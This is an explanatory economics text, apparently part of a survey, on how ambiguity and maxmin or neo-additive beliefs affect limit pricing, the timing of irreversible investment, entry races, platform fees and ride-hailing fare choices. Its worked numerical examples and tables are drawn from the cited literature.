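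Pair B also shows that the prediction depends on how the entrant updates its beliefs. Suppose a maxmin entrant sees a price of 6, updates each prior by Bayes' rule and applies the maxmin rule again. Under B2, the incumbent's cost is now 0 with probability 0.8, so the entrant expects to lose 2 and stays out, although it had planned to enter. Hanany and colleagues exclude such reversals by requiring each firm's plan to remain optimal at every stage, which needs a different updating rule. Their requirement also excludes the empty threat to flood the market after entry. With pair A, both methods keep the entrant out.

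### When the entrant does not know demand

An incumbent can also use a low price to hide strong demand. In Sun (2020), *Entry Deterrence Game Under Ambiguity*, the incumbent knows the probability that demand will be high, while the entrant has several priors. A high price reveals a promising market. When the entrant sees a low price, it plans for the weakest demand at which the incumbent would charge that price.

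Suppose production is free and the price is a − Q, where Q is total output. The firms do not know a when they choose their outputs, but the incumbent knows the expected value of a. With a set-up cost of 16, the entrant breaks even when this expected value is 12. A monopolist would then sell 6 units at a price of 6. To make a stronger market look like this one, the incumbent must also charge 6 and turn away customers so that it sells only 6 units.

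If the expected value of a is 15, the incumbent loses 20.25 by imitating the break-even market and gains 31.25 by keeping the entrant out. At 18, the loss and the gain are both 45. The incumbent therefore imitates the break-even market when the expected value is between 12 and 18, and charges its ordinary monopoly price when it is higher.

A maxmin entrant that sees a price of 6 assumes the worst case, a value of 12, so it expects no profit and stays out. An entrant with a single prior that thought all values from 12 to 18 equally likely would expect a profit of 9.3 and enter. An incumbent that charged 6 to disguise a higher value would then give up profit without deterring entry. Limit pricing works in this example because the maxmin entrant gives no weight to values above 12.

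Sun derives the conditions under which limit pricing occurs and concludes that ambiguity makes entry less likely. An earlier version of the model, in Sun's *Essays on two-player games with asymmetric information* (2016), also covers the case where the incumbent knows the true state of demand.

### Who gains from limit pricing?

Buyers get a lower price before the entry decision but miss the benefit of competition afterwards. In the example with uncertain costs, the medium-cost incumbent first charges 6 instead of 7.5, which adds 7.9 to consumer surplus. Entry would later have lowered the price to 6, so buyers then lose the same amount. They lose overall if the later period is longer than the first. If the two periods are equally long, total surplus rises by 7, because the incumbent gains 9 and the entrant gives up a profit of 2.

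Sun found that limit pricing does more harm in markets with higher expected demand. The figures for the demand example show why, assuming that the periods are equally long and the incumbent serves the keenest buyers first.

| Expected value of a | Change in consumer surplus | Change in incumbent's profit | Entrant's lost profit | Change in total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −14 | 11 | 9 | −12 |
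| 18 | −18 | 0 | 20 | −38 |

In the stronger market, the incumbent turns away more customers to keep up the disguise, and it also keeps out a more profitable rival.

### Optimistic entrants

Some firms enter markets where they should expect to lose money. Frank Knight argued in 1921 that entrepreneurs tend to be less averse to ambiguity than other people. Eichberger and colleagues cite interviews from 1988 in which new entrepreneurs' estimates of their chances of success were unrelated to their education, experience or starting capital.

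In the entry game, optimism makes no difference to an entrant that already expects the incumbent to accommodate, because its best case is the same as its best estimate. It matters when a price war is a real possibility. If the best estimate gives a price war a probability of 0.5, the expected profit from entry is −1. With an optimism weight λ on accommodation and γ on a price war, entry is worth

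−1 + 5λ − 5γ,

so the firm enters if λ exceeds γ by at least 0.2. A threat that would keep out an expected-profit firm may therefore fail against an optimist. Buyers benefit whether the incumbent accommodates or fights, since both bring the price down, though the benefit may be short-lived if a price war drives the entrant out.

An entrant's optimism can also make the incumbent less aggressive. In the earlier Cournot model with a unit cost of 0.2, an entrant with λ = 0.3 and γ = 0 produces 0.315 instead of 0.267. An incumbent that recognises this optimism cuts its output to 0.242, and the entrant's profit before the entry cost rises from 0.071 to 0.076. The next table subtracts the entry cost.

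| Entry cost | Profit of an expected-profit entrant | Value the optimist puts on entry | Optimist's actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | −0.004 | 0.024 | 0.001 |
| 0.090 | −0.019 | 0.009 | −0.014 |

At the lower entry cost, the optimist makes a small profit in a market where an expected-profit firm would make a loss. At the higher cost, it still enters but loses money. In both cases the price falls from the monopoly level of 0.60 to 0.44, and consumer surplus nearly doubles, from 0.080 to 0.155. But total surplus falls. At an entry cost of 0.090, it drops from 0.240 to 0.201 because the incumbent's profit falls by 0.101 and the entrant does not recover its costs.

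## How does ambiguity change the timing of entry and investment?

A potential entrant can often wait before deciding. Waiting is valuable when the firm cannot recover the cost of entry, because it can watch the market before committing. Ambiguity usually makes a firm wait longer if its profits will still be uncertain after it invests, but it makes the firm invest sooner if investing ends the uncertainty.

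### The option to wait

Suppose a firm owns a patent that it can use only by building a factory for 100. The factory has no other use, so the investment is irreversible. The factory would earn 35 this year, then 160 next year in a boom or 40 in a slump, after which the patent expires. Ignore interest, and let the probability of a boom be one half. If the firm builds now, it expects a net profit of 35 + 100 − 100 = 35. If it waits, it will build only in a boom, so it expects 0.5 × (160 − 100) = 30. It therefore builds now.

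Nishimura and Ozaki used an example of this kind in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (2002, published 2007) to compare risk with ambiguity. More risk means that the boom and the slump are further apart, while more ambiguity means a wider range for the probability of a boom.

| | Build now | Wait | Value of the patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| More risk: profit next year is 180 or 20 | 35 | 40 | 40 |
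| Ambiguity: probability of a boom is 0.3–0.7 | 11 | 18 | 18 |

More risk and more ambiguity both lead the firm to wait, but risk raises the value of the patent while ambiguity lowers it. Risk makes waiting more attractive because the firm gains from a bigger boom and avoids the deeper slump. Ambiguity makes both choices less attractive, especially building now. A firm that builds now earns 120 more in a boom than in a slump, while a firm that waits earns only 60 more, so a lower probability of a boom reduces the value of waiting by half as much.

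### Ambiguity about growth

In Nishimura and Ozaki's main model, the patent never expires, and the factory's yearly profit x grows at an average rate µ with random shocks of volatility σ. If the discount rate is r, a factory that now earns x is worth x/(r−µ). A firm that plans to build when profit reaches a trigger x̂ values the patent at

(x/x̂)^β × [x̂/(r−µ) − I],

where I is the cost of the factory. The bracket is the net gain on the day the firm builds, and (x/x̂)^β is the average discount for the time it takes profit to reach the trigger. The exponent β is the positive solution of ½σ²β(β−1) + µβ − r = 0. The trigger that maximises the value of the patent is

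x̂ = [β/(β−1)] × (r−µ)I.

Nishimura and Ozaki then replaced the single growth rate with a band from µ − κσ to µ + κσ. The growth rate can vary over time anywhere within this band. Zengjing Chen and Larry Epstein, who devised this set of priors, called it κ-ignorance. A larger κ means more ambiguity. For a firm without rivals, the worst-case prior is constant growth at the bottom of the band, so the formulas still hold with µ − κσ in place of µ.

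Let r be 0.08, µ 0.02, σ 0.2 and κ 0.1, so that growth lies between 0 and 0.04. Ambiguity then raises β from 2 to 2.56. If the factory costs 100, the trigger rises about 9 per cent, from 12 to 13.1. The next table values the factory and the patent when profit is 8. Its second row shows a firm with no ambiguity but enough extra volatility to raise the trigger by the same amount.

| | Value of the factory | Value of the patent | Firm builds when profit reaches |
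|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.2, κ = 0 | 133 | 44.4 | 12.0 |
| σ = 0.236, κ = 0 | 133 | 47.7 | 13.1 |
| σ = 0.2, κ = 0.1 | 100 | 18.0 | 13.1 |

The timing of construction alone does not distinguish the last two firms, but they would sell their patents at very different prices.

The firm facing ambiguity builds at a lower factory value than the firm in the first row, 164 instead of 200, because it sees less benefit in waiting. But it assumes no growth, so profit has to be higher before the factory is worth even 164. Volatility also has a second effect on this firm, because a higher σ widens its band of growth rates. At σ = 0.3, the band would run from −0.01 to 0.05.

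### When investing ends the uncertainty

Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, found that ambiguity can also speed up investment, depending on whether the firm still faces ambiguity after it invests.

In one of their models, a new value x is drawn independently each period. The firm has a contaminated prior, with best estimate π and pessimism weight γ. If investing brings a single payment of x, the firm invests when x reaches the level x\* at which

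x\* − I = [δ(1−γ)/(1−δ)] × E_π[max(x − x\*, 0)].

The discount factor δ is the value today of 1 received next period. The left side is the gain from investing now, and the right side is the value of waiting for a better offer. Ambiguity reduces only the right side, so x\* falls. If the project instead pays a new x every period forever, ambiguity also reduces the expected value of the later payments, and Miao and Wang prove that this effect is stronger.

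Suppose δ is 0.9 and x is evenly spread from 0 to 100 under the best estimate. A project that pays out once costs 50, and one that pays out every year costs 500.

| γ | x\* with a single payment | x\* with yearly payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| 0.05 | 75.6 | 83.8 |
| 0.1 | 75.1 | 95.7 |

The delay is much larger than the acceleration here, and with yearly payments the firm never invests once γ exceeds 1/9. A firm that enters a market usually expects years of uncertain profits, so the delay is more relevant to entry. The acceleration applies to cases like selling a patent at an agreed price. Accepting a job also ends a search, and Nishimura and Ozaki had earlier found that ambiguity makes job seekers accept sooner.

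The same reasoning applies to exit. Ambiguity about future profits makes a firm leave earlier if it knows what it will get for its assets. If the sale price is also ambiguous, the firm may stay longer. At γ = 1, the value of waiting disappears, and the firm invests or leaves as soon as doing so is profitable in the worst case.

### A leader's two fears

The first firm to enter a market must also consider when a rival will follow. *Fear of the Market or Fear of the Competitor?* (Hellmann and Thijssen, 2016) studies two firms that can each make an irreversible investment. A firm's profit is a multiple of a market index x, which grows like the factory's profit above. The leader earns Mx while alone and Dx once the rival invests. Firm 1 has a growth band, while firm 2 has a single prior.

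The leader has no further decision to make, so the follower faces the problem that Nishimura and Ozaki solved. Suppose M is 2, D is 1, each investment costs 100 and a firm earns nothing until it invests. With the growth figures used above, firm 2 would invest as the follower when the index reaches 12, and firm 1 would do so when it reaches 13.1.

The leader has two opposing fears. Slow growth would reduce its profits, but fast growth would bring the rival in sooner. To see which is worse, suppose that firm 1 leads and always plans for the lowest growth rate. If the rival follows when the index reaches x_F, the leader's investment is worth

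L(x) = Mx/(r−µ) − [(M−D)x_F/(r−µ)] × (x/x_F)^β,

with µ and β both taken at the lowest growth rate. The first term is the value of having the market to itself for ever. The second is the value it loses when the rival invests, discounted for the expected delay.

Slow growth is the worst case as long as L rises with x, because the leader then wants the index to grow. The slope of L falls as x rises, so we need to check only the point just before the rival invests. The slope there is

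[M − β(M−D)]/(r−µ),

and it is zero or positive if and only if

(M−D)/M ≤ 1/β.

The left side is the share of its profit that the leader loses to the rival. At a growth rate of 0, β is 2.56, so the lowest growth rate is always the worst case only if this share is at most 39 per cent. The same condition appears in an earlier draft by Hellmann and Thijssen (2015), *Ambiguity in a Real Option Game*, but the 2016 version corrects the formula for the point where the worst case changes. In the abstract of the published version, by Thijssen and Hellmann (2018), the leader's worst-case growth rate also moves between the lowest and the highest.

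In the example, the leader loses half its profit, so the condition fails. The value of its investment rises to 156 when the index reaches 10.2, then falls to 150 at 12, the level at which the rival invests. The leader plans for a growth rate of 0 when the index is below 10.2 and 0.04 when it is between 10.2 and 12. If M were 1.5, the leader would lose only a third of its profit and would fear slow growth throughout.

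The change of worst case has little effect on the numbers here. A leader that always planned for zero growth would overvalue its investment by less than half of 1 per cent.

### Which firm invests first?

Each firm would like to lead, but neither wants to invest too early. If firm 2 were sure that its rival would not invest first, it would wait until the index reached 6. Because its rival might invest first, firm 2 invests earlier.

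The method for solving such races comes from Frank Riedel and Jan-Henrik Steg's *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2014). It starts by finding, for each firm, the lowest index at which leading is worth as much as following. Above the higher of these two levels, both firms want to lead, and a race begins. The firm with the lower level invests just as the race is about to start, when its rival is indifferent between leading and following. Hellmann and Thijssen call this a pre-emptive equilibrium.

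| | No ambiguity | Firm 1 has κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 is willing to lead from | 4.00 | 4.75 |
| Firm 2 is willing to lead from | 4.00 | 3.89 |
| First investment | 4.00 | 4.75 |
| Second investment | 12.0 | 13.1 |

Ambiguity makes firm 1 less eager to lead, so firm 2 can wait longer before investing and still lead. Firm 2 also has the market to itself until the index reaches 13.1 instead of 12. When the index is 3, firm 2's position is worth 11.8, compared with 6.3 if neither firm faced ambiguity. Thijssen and Hellmann likewise report that one firm's ambiguity can make the other more valuable.

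If firm 1 is reluctant enough, firm 2 can invest at the index it would choose without any threat of pre-emption. The equilibrium is then sequential. In one of Hellmann and Thijssen's numerical examples, where the two firms have equal costs, the equilibrium changes from pre-emptive to sequential when κ reaches about 0.48.

When neither firm faces ambiguity, the one with the lower investment cost always leads, as Grzegorz Pawlina and Peter Kort showed in 2006. Under ambiguity, the higher-cost firm can lead. In the example above, firm 2 still invests first if its cost is up to about 13 per cent higher than firm 1's. Hellmann and Thijssen's example has more ambiguity, with κ = 0.5 and a growth band from −1 to 9 per cent.

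| Firm 2's cost relative to firm 1's | First to invest | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.95 | Firm 2 | Sequential |
| 0.95–1.35 | Firm 2 | Pre-emptive |
| 1.35–1.5 | Firm 1 | Pre-emptive |
| Above 1.5 | Firm 1 | Sequential |

These results assume that each firm knows the other's cost and degree of ambiguity, and can therefore work out the point at which the other would follow. The leader is unsure only how soon the market will reach that point. A leader that did not know the point at which its rival would follow would have a further reason for caution, which the model leaves out.

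### Why plans can change

A decision maker with a set of priors may make a plan and later refuse to carry it out, as one maxmin entrant did after seeing a low price in the limit-pricing example. Ellsberg's three-colour urn is a simpler example. A bettor prefers a bet on black or yellow, which wins with probability 2/3, to a bet on red or yellow, which may win with probability of only 1/3.

Suppose that someone draws the ball, says whether it is yellow, and lets the bettor switch bets. If it is yellow, both bets win. Otherwise, the bettor updates each prior by Bayes' rule, which puts the probability of red between 1/3 and 1 and the probability of black between 0 and 2/3, so the bettor switches to red. A bettor who foresees this switch knows that it will replace the better bet with the worse one. With a prize of $100, and utility equal to money, the bettor would pay up to $33 not to hear the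 announcement.

Plans stay consistent if the set of priors is rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of a belief about what happens first and a belief about what happens afterwards. In their proof, Nishimura and Ozaki join the worst prior for events up to some date to the worst prior for events after it. A rectangular set always contains this joined prior, so the firm's original plan already accounts for the worst case it will consider later. The firm can then solve its problem backwards, one step at a time. Miao and Wang get the same result by starting from sets of one-period-ahead beliefs, an approach for which Epstein and Martin Schneider provided axioms in 2003.

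Making a set rectangular can mean adding priors that the decision maker knows to be false. In the urn, the probability of yellow is between 0 and 2/3, and the probability of red if the ball is not yellow is between 1/3 and 1. If any value in the first range can be combined with any value in the second, the overall probability of red can be anything from 1/9 to 1, although the bettor knows that it is 1/3. The bet on red or yellow is still worth 1/3, but the bet on black or yellow is now worth nothing. The bettor no longer changes plans, but now prefers the bet on red or yellow, contrary to Ellsberg's choices.

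κ-ignorance is rectangular because the growth rate can take any value in the band at any moment, whatever it was before. For a follower, the extra priors make no difference, since constant growth at the lowest rate is the worst case anyway. The leader's worst case can switch from slow to fast growth only because the set allows growth to change in this way.

The drawback of κ-ignorance is that the firm never learns. Even after decades of 4 per cent growth, it fears that growth will be zero from tomorrow. A firm with a single prior over a fixed but unknown growth rate would revise its estimate as profits came in. *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability* (2025) analyses the investment decision when the growth rate is unknown in this way.

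### Are such choices irrational?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, object to treating Ellsberg's choices as rational because, they argue, doing so also means accepting behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as avoiding information or letting irrelevant sunk costs affect a decision.

The bettor who pays not to hear whether the ball is yellow is avoiding information. A bettor who instead sticks to the plan has a problem like that of sunk costs. After learning that the ball is not yellow, this bettor chooses black if the original bets would have paid on yellow, and red if they would not, even though what yellow would have paid can no longer affect the outcome.

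Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that the seemingly unreasonable behaviour results from basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. One is that the bettor in the urn example cannot make Ellsberg's choices, stick to every plan and also ignore payoffs that are no longer possible. A bettor who does not stick to every plan may reasonably turn down free information, because going without it helps them keep to the plan.

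The objection is weaker against the investment models than against maxmin expected utility in general, because a firm with κ-ignorance never has a reason to refuse free information. But this depends on assuming that the firm's set of priors is rectangular, and a firm's actual doubts about growth need not have that form. For example, a firm that thinks growth is constant but does not know the rate has a non-rectangular set. If that firm might invest first and then lose a large share of its profit to a follower, its plans could still change over time.

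## How does a platform price when a rival may appear?

A platform is a business that brings two groups of users together, such as riders and drivers. If it has no rival, it can charge them everything they gain from dealing with each other. In *Platform Competition as Network Contestability*, Gilles and Diamantaras (2013) found that a platform that fears a rival may appear often still charges its full monopoly fee, especially if the rival would take most of its business.

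### One platform and two users

In the model, two users can deal with each other only through the platform. Each chooses a level of participation between 0 and 1, and each user's gain rises with both levels. The platform charges each user an access fee, and the two fees can differ. If either fee is higher than that user's gain, the platform earns nothing, because it needs both users.

Without a rival, both users participate fully and the platform takes their whole gain in fees. The outcome is still efficient, because the users create as much value as they can and the fees only determine who gets it.

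Gilles and Diamantaras then gave the platform a neo-additive belief. The platform's best estimate is that both users will participate fully, and its worst case is that a rival draws away some or all of their activity. In the simplest version, each user gains 1 with full participation but only σ if the rival appears, where the loyalty level σ is the share of activity that would stay on the platform.

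The platform's payoff is the sum of the two fees multiplied by the level of activity. Gilles and Diamantaras include activity because a busy platform is likely to be more profitable in future.

If the rival appears, users will pay no more than σ, so the platform only needs to compare fees of 1 and σ. A fee between the two would lose the users in the worst case, just as a fee of 1 would, and would bring in less otherwise. The two fees are worth

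V(1) = 2(1−γ)

V(σ) = 2(1−γ)σ + 2γσ².

The last term is the worst case, in which the platform collects 2σ in fees and activity is σ. The optimism weight λ drops out because the platform's best case is the same as its best estimate. The platform therefore keeps the full fee if and only if

(1−γ)(1−σ) ≥ γσ².

At γ = 0.5, it does so when σ is below about 0.62. At γ = 0.2, the limit is about 0.83.

| γ | σ | Value of charging 1 | Value of charging σ | Fee chosen |
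|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.54 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.60 | 1.76 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 0.8 |

The platform keeps the full fee for about 60 per cent of all possible combinations of γ and σ.

### Why a more damaging rival protects the full fee

In this model, a platform cuts its fee least when it has most to lose, because a lower σ makes a fee cut both more expensive and less useful. The platform has to cut further to keep any users, and it keeps less activity if the rival appears.

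Suppose γ is 0.5, so the platform gives equal weight to the two cases. If σ is 0.8, cutting the fee costs 0.2 per user when no rival appears and saves 0.64 when one does. If σ is 0.5, the cut costs 0.5 and saves only 0.25.

A more pessimistic platform is more willing to cut its fee, because it puts more weight on the case in which the cut is worthwhile. The platform keeps the full fee until γ reaches 0.24 when σ = 0.8, and until γ reaches 0.67 when σ = 0.5.

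Gilles and Diamantaras offer a different explanation, that the platform is "grasping at straws" and takes what it can while it still has monopoly power. That would be a reason to charge a high fee now and a lower one later, but the platform in the model sets its fee only once. They acknowledge that the idea needs a dynamic model with at least two platforms.

The paper also describes the lower fee as competitive, though it can be far above cost, which is zero in the model. At γ = 0.5, the fee drops from 1 to 0.62 when σ passes 0.62, then rises again with σ, so the platform never takes less than 62 per cent of its users' gains. A fee below 0.39 would require a γ above 0.8.

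The exact limits depend on how much the platform cares about activity. If it cared only about fees, it would keep the full fee whenever σ was at most 1−γ, so the limits would fall to 0.5 at γ = 0.5 and 0.8 at γ = 0.2.

Network effects favour the full fee, because each user gains more from the platform when others use it more. In one variant, each user's gain is the product of the two participation levels. If a rival led both users to reduce their participation to 0.75, σ would be only 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. A platform with γ = 0.5 would then keep its full fee, even though each user kept three-quarters of their activity on it.

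### Microsoft, supermarkets and Amazon

Gilles and Diamantaras illustrate the full fee with Microsoft, which in 2013 still earned most of its revenue from Windows and Office while users were moving to mobile devices. They also mention the maker of the BlackBerry phone. Both examples show established platforms losing ground, but neither includes data on fees, loyalty or pessimism. Windows could fit the model either because Microsoft expected to lose most of its users to a rival or because it thought a rival was unlikely to appear.

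Microsoft also faced a US antitrust case over its efforts to protect its position. A firm that acts against potential rivals is clearly worried about them, but a worried platform in the model can only change its fee.

Gilles and Diamantaras use supermarkets as their example of a lower fee. They expect supermarkets to have a high γ, because price competition is normal in retailing, and a high σ, because customers trust established chains. But in the model, a supermarket with σ = 0.9 takes 90 per cent of its users' gains, which is hard to reconcile with strong price competition. Supermarkets' rivals are also in the market already, so an ordinary model of price competition would explain low prices without assuming ambiguity.

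The paper introduces its main idea with the example of Amazon, whose customers could turn to other booksellers if it raised its prices. Higher prices would also encourage new online bookshops to open. The formal model leaves out both responses, since the fee affects neither the rival's chance of appearing nor the loyalty level.

### What changes if the rival can respond?

The model describes only the platform's beliefs about a rival. The rival sets no fee and earns no profit, so σ cannot depend on what the rival charges. By contrast, *Duopolistic platform competition for revenue and throughput* (2020) has two active platforms that offer the same service, set their own prices and face no ambiguity. It proves that a Nash equilibrium exists for every value of its loyalty parameter.

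The main result can change if the fee affects entry. Suppose γ and σ are both 0.5, and a fee of 0.6 would certainly keep the rival out. That fee earns 1.2, while the full fee is worth 1.0, so the platform cuts its fee, which is called limit pricing. A lower σ no longer discourages the cut, because the platform expects to keep all its users.

The result also does not require ambiguity, because a platform that maximised expected profit and assigned probability γ to the rival appearing would choose the same fee in every case.

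Gilles and Diamantaras planned a follow-up with two platforms. *Critical Nodes In Directed Networks* (2014) builds on their work by studying when other members of a network can take over an intermediary's connections. The original remains a working paper, and EconPapers, an online index, lists one citation of it.

### Riders who face a fixed fare or a range

A platform's users may face ambiguity too. Tan and Fabrizi (2020), in *Consumer Decision-making under Uncertainty on Digital Platforms*, compared two ride-hailing services in New Zealand. In August 2019, Uber offered a trip across Auckland for a fixed 10.54 New Zealand dollars, while its rival Zoomy quoted 10 to 13 dollars.

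In their model, riders follow the α-maxmin rule and the platforms maximise expected profit. A rider treats a range from a to b as if it were a fare of

αb + (1−α)a,

where α is again the weight on the worst case. (Tan and Fabrizi describe α as the weight on the best case, but their formula puts it on the highest fare.) Given a fixed fare of p, the rider chooses the range if α is below (p − a)/(b − a). A maxmin rider has α = 1 and chooses the range only if even its top is below the fixed fare.

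Tan and Fabrizi assume a distribution of α in which 18.75 per cent of riders are ambiguity-loving, with α below 1/2. They based the distribution on laboratory sessions in which 113 people bet on an Ellsberg urn. Of the 110 whose attitudes they could classify, 41.8 per cent were ambiguity-averse, 41.8 per cent were neutral and 16.4 per cent were ambiguity-loving.

In the solution they emphasise, the highest fare in Zoomy's range is five times the lowest, and Uber's fare is halfway between them. If Zoomy's range is 2 to 10, for example, Uber charges 6. Ambiguity-loving riders choose Zoomy, giving it 18.75 per cent of the market, and the rest choose Uber.

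This solution is not an equilibrium if Zoomy can choose any range. Zoomy earns about 0.96 per rider in the market with a range of 2 to 10, but a range of 5 to 5.90 would attract every rider and earn at least 5. The model also fits the Auckland quotes poorly. Only riders with α below 0.18 would choose Zoomy's range over Uber's fare, and fewer than 1 per cent of riders in the assumed distribution are that optimistic.

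*Consumer (and Driver) Decision-making Under Uncertainty on Digital Platforms* (Tan and Fabrizi, 2021) adds drivers, who also choose between the two services. A lower price range now attracts riders but puts off drivers, which limits undercutting. The market shares stay the same, and Uber charges riders the full value of the trip. But Zoomy's profit is highest when its range is as narrow as possible, so the model does not explain why a platform would quote a range as wide as 10 to 13 dollars.

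Tan and Fabrizi also tested riders' choices with 34 people. In each of 21 rounds, each person chose between a fixed fare and a range of fares. The fixed fare was always in the middle of the range, so the model predicts that ambiguity-averse people will reject the range, ambiguity-loving people will accept it and neutral people will be indifferent.

| Attitude in the urn bets | People | Share of rounds in which they chose the range |
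|---|---|---|
| Averse | 11 | 43% |
| Neutral | 19 | 62% |
| Loving | 4 | 38% |
| All | 34 | 53% |

As predicted, ambiguity-averse people chose the range less often than ambiguity-neutral people, though they still chose it in more than two-fifths of rounds. The ambiguity-loving group chose it least, contrary to the model, but that group had only four people, too few to establish a pattern. The pandemic then delayed further sessions.

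### Fares that are only partly fixed

Upfront pricing can still leave riders and drivers uncertain. *Pricing rides as option contracts* (2026) models a contract in which the rider pays the quoted fare if the trip's eventual price reaches a cutoff, such as 20 per cent above the quote, but bears any smaller overrun. With a quote of 10 dollars and that cutoff, a maxmin rider's worst case is a fare just under 12 dollars, so this rider would prefer a range of fares capped at 11 dollars. Drivers interviewed for *Rideshare Transparency* (2024) found upfront estimates of their earnings unreliable, partly because the estimates ignored current driving conditions.

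According to *Nudging Ride-hailing Platform Users to Book a Ride when Fares are Low* (Riyanto, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), users of the South-East Asian service Grab often hesitate to book because they do not know what counts as a low fare.

Many riders do not compare both services, although Tan and Fabrizi assume that they do. ThePrint's *Americans losing money on cabs* describes a US study that found an average gap of about 14 per cent, or $3.50, between Uber's and Lyft's fares for the same trip, but riders rarely checked both. This habit would raise σ in Gilles and Diamantaras's model, even if users felt no loyalty to the platform.

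Reducing users' uncertainty can benefit a platform. In *Microstructure and Ambiguity* (Easley and O'Hara, 2010), a stock exchange attracts more trading by designing its market so that inexperienced investors perceive less ambiguity. Competition may weaken this incentive. In a model without ambiguity, Hagiu and Halaburda found that a monopoly platform earns more when its users are well informed, while competing platforms in a market of fixed size earn more when users are uninformed. Lang and Wasser (2026) study ambiguity in *Benefits and Challenges of Ambiguous Product Information*, but with a single seller. They show that ambiguous product information can benefit either the seller or the buyer.

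### Are there models with two active platforms?

As of late 2026, there seems to be no published model in which two active platforms each face ambiguity about what the other will do. Gilles and Diamantaras model ambiguity without an active rival, while Tan and Fabrizi model two active platforms but place the ambiguity among the platforms' users.

*Asymmetric Platform Oligopoly* (Peitz and Sato, 2025) supplies one of the missing parts, a model of competition between platforms of different sizes. *Platform Entry in Two-Sided Markets Under Asymmetric Beliefs* (Geng, 2025) supplies another by studying an incumbent and an entrant when users are pessimistic about the entrant. This pessimism is a forecast, not a set of priors as in maxmin expected utility. Geng finds that a potential entrant can benefit consumers even if it stays out, the effect Gilles and Diamantaras had in mind with Amazon.

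A fuller model would also need loyalty to differ between users. *Platform competition and strategic trade-offs for complementors* (Loh and Elsas-Nicolle, 2026) examined Epic Games' entry into the PC games market, which Steam had dominated. Independent developers were more likely to sell through both platforms, while developers of multiplayer games, who depend more on a large community of players, were less likely to.

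It is unclear whether pessimism would raise or lower fees in such a model. In the earlier Bertrand examples, prices were strategic complements, so a firm that feared a low rival price lowered its own. Li, Li and Luo (2026) find in *Hybrid Platform Competition* that strong network effects can turn platforms' prices into strategic substitutes. A platform that feared a price cut would then raise its own price. For example, if its best response to a rival price of p₂ is 60 − 0.25p₂, it charges 48 when it expects the rival to charge 48. If it instead puts a weight of 0.8 on a rival price of 48 and 0.2 on a price of 28, it acts as if the rival charged 44 and raises its own price to 49.

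## Can the predictions be told apart from those of expected-profit models?

We can usually explain a pessimistic firm's choice on a single occasion without the maxmin rule, by supposing that the firm maximises expected profit under one suitably pessimistic prior. Two models that predict the same behaviour are observationally equivalent. The equivalence is exact in the basic oligopoly models, but it can fail when a firm must pick from a few separate options, or when we can compare choices made on different occasions or by different firms.

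### One gloomy prior in place of many

In the price model of Eichberger and colleagues, the worst thing a rival can do is to charge its unit cost c, whatever price the firm itself sets. A pessimistic firm therefore has the same worst-case prior for every price it considers. With λ = 0, it values a price of p₁ at

V₁ = (1−γ) u(p₁, p₂) + γ u(p₁, c),

where u is profit. This is also the expected profit of a firm with a single prior that gives a rival price of p₂ a probability of 1−γ and a price of c a probability of γ. The two firms rank all prices in the same way.

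In the earlier example with a unit cost of 1 and γ = 0.2, both firms charge 3.81. An expected-profit firm would charge the same price if it thought its rival would charge 3.81 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. A firm that was certain its rival would charge 3.25 would also charge 3.81, because only the rival's average price matters when demand is linear. In the quantity model, such a prior has the same effect as a higher unit cost.

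The pessimistic prior is wrong, though, because it puts the rival's average price at 3.25 and the rival actually charges 3.81. The usual expected-profit model requires priors to be correct in equilibrium, which gives a price of 4. The maxmin prediction can therefore be told apart from that of an expected-profit model with correct priors, but not from that of a model that allows mistaken ones.

Data on forecasts could distinguish the maxmin firm from the mistaken one. The maxmin firm's best estimate of its rival's price, 3.81, is correct, but the firm does not charge 3.95, the best response to that price. The mistaken firm forecasts an average price of 3.25 and responds optimally to its forecast. It should also revise that forecast after many periods without a price war.

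### Why one prior is usually enough

The worst case may also change with the firm's action, as it did for the market leader that feared slow growth at some times and fast growth at others. Even then, a single prior can often explain the firm's choice.

Let U(x, P) be the expected profit from choice x under prior P. Suppose there are finitely many states, the set of priors C is convex and compact, and the firm chooses x from a closed and bounded interval. Suppose also that profit is continuous and concave in x in every state. By a minimax theorem,

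max over x of min over P of U(x, P) = min over P of max over x of U(x, P).

Call this number v. On the left, v is the value of the maxmin choice, x\*. On the right, the firm learns P before it chooses, and P\* is the prior in C that leaves it with the least. It follows that

v ≤ U(x\*, P\*) ≤ v.

The first inequality holds because x\* yields at least v under every prior in C. The second holds because no choice yields more than v under P\*. So x\* yields exactly v under P\*, and a firm that held only the prior P\* could not do better than by choosing x\*.

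The earlier example with two demand curves illustrates P\*. The price is either 1 − Q or 0.7 − 0.5Q, the unit cost is 0.2, and the rival produces 0.3. A maxmin firm also produces 0.3, which brings total output to the point where the curves cross. Expected profit there is the same under every prior, but 0.3 is the best output only under the prior that gives the steep curve, 1 − Q, a probability of 1/3.

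Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion by assuming that the decision maker can choose any lottery over the available options, rather than that profit is concave. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, explain the result with a lemma that David Pearce proved in 1984. With finitely many states, if an option is not best under any prior, some lottery over the options has a higher expected payoff in every state. A maxmin decision maker never picks an option when something better in every state is available. So if every lottery is available, each choice must be best under some prior. Kuzmics notes that this holds even for Wald's own minimax rule. The decision maker's preferences may still violate expected utility, but an observer cannot detect this from the choices.

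Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016), in *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability*, extended Pearce's lemma to infinitely many options and states. When the set of states is compact and payoffs are bounded and continuous in the choice and in the state, an option is best under some prior if and only if no lottery over finitely many options beats it in every state.

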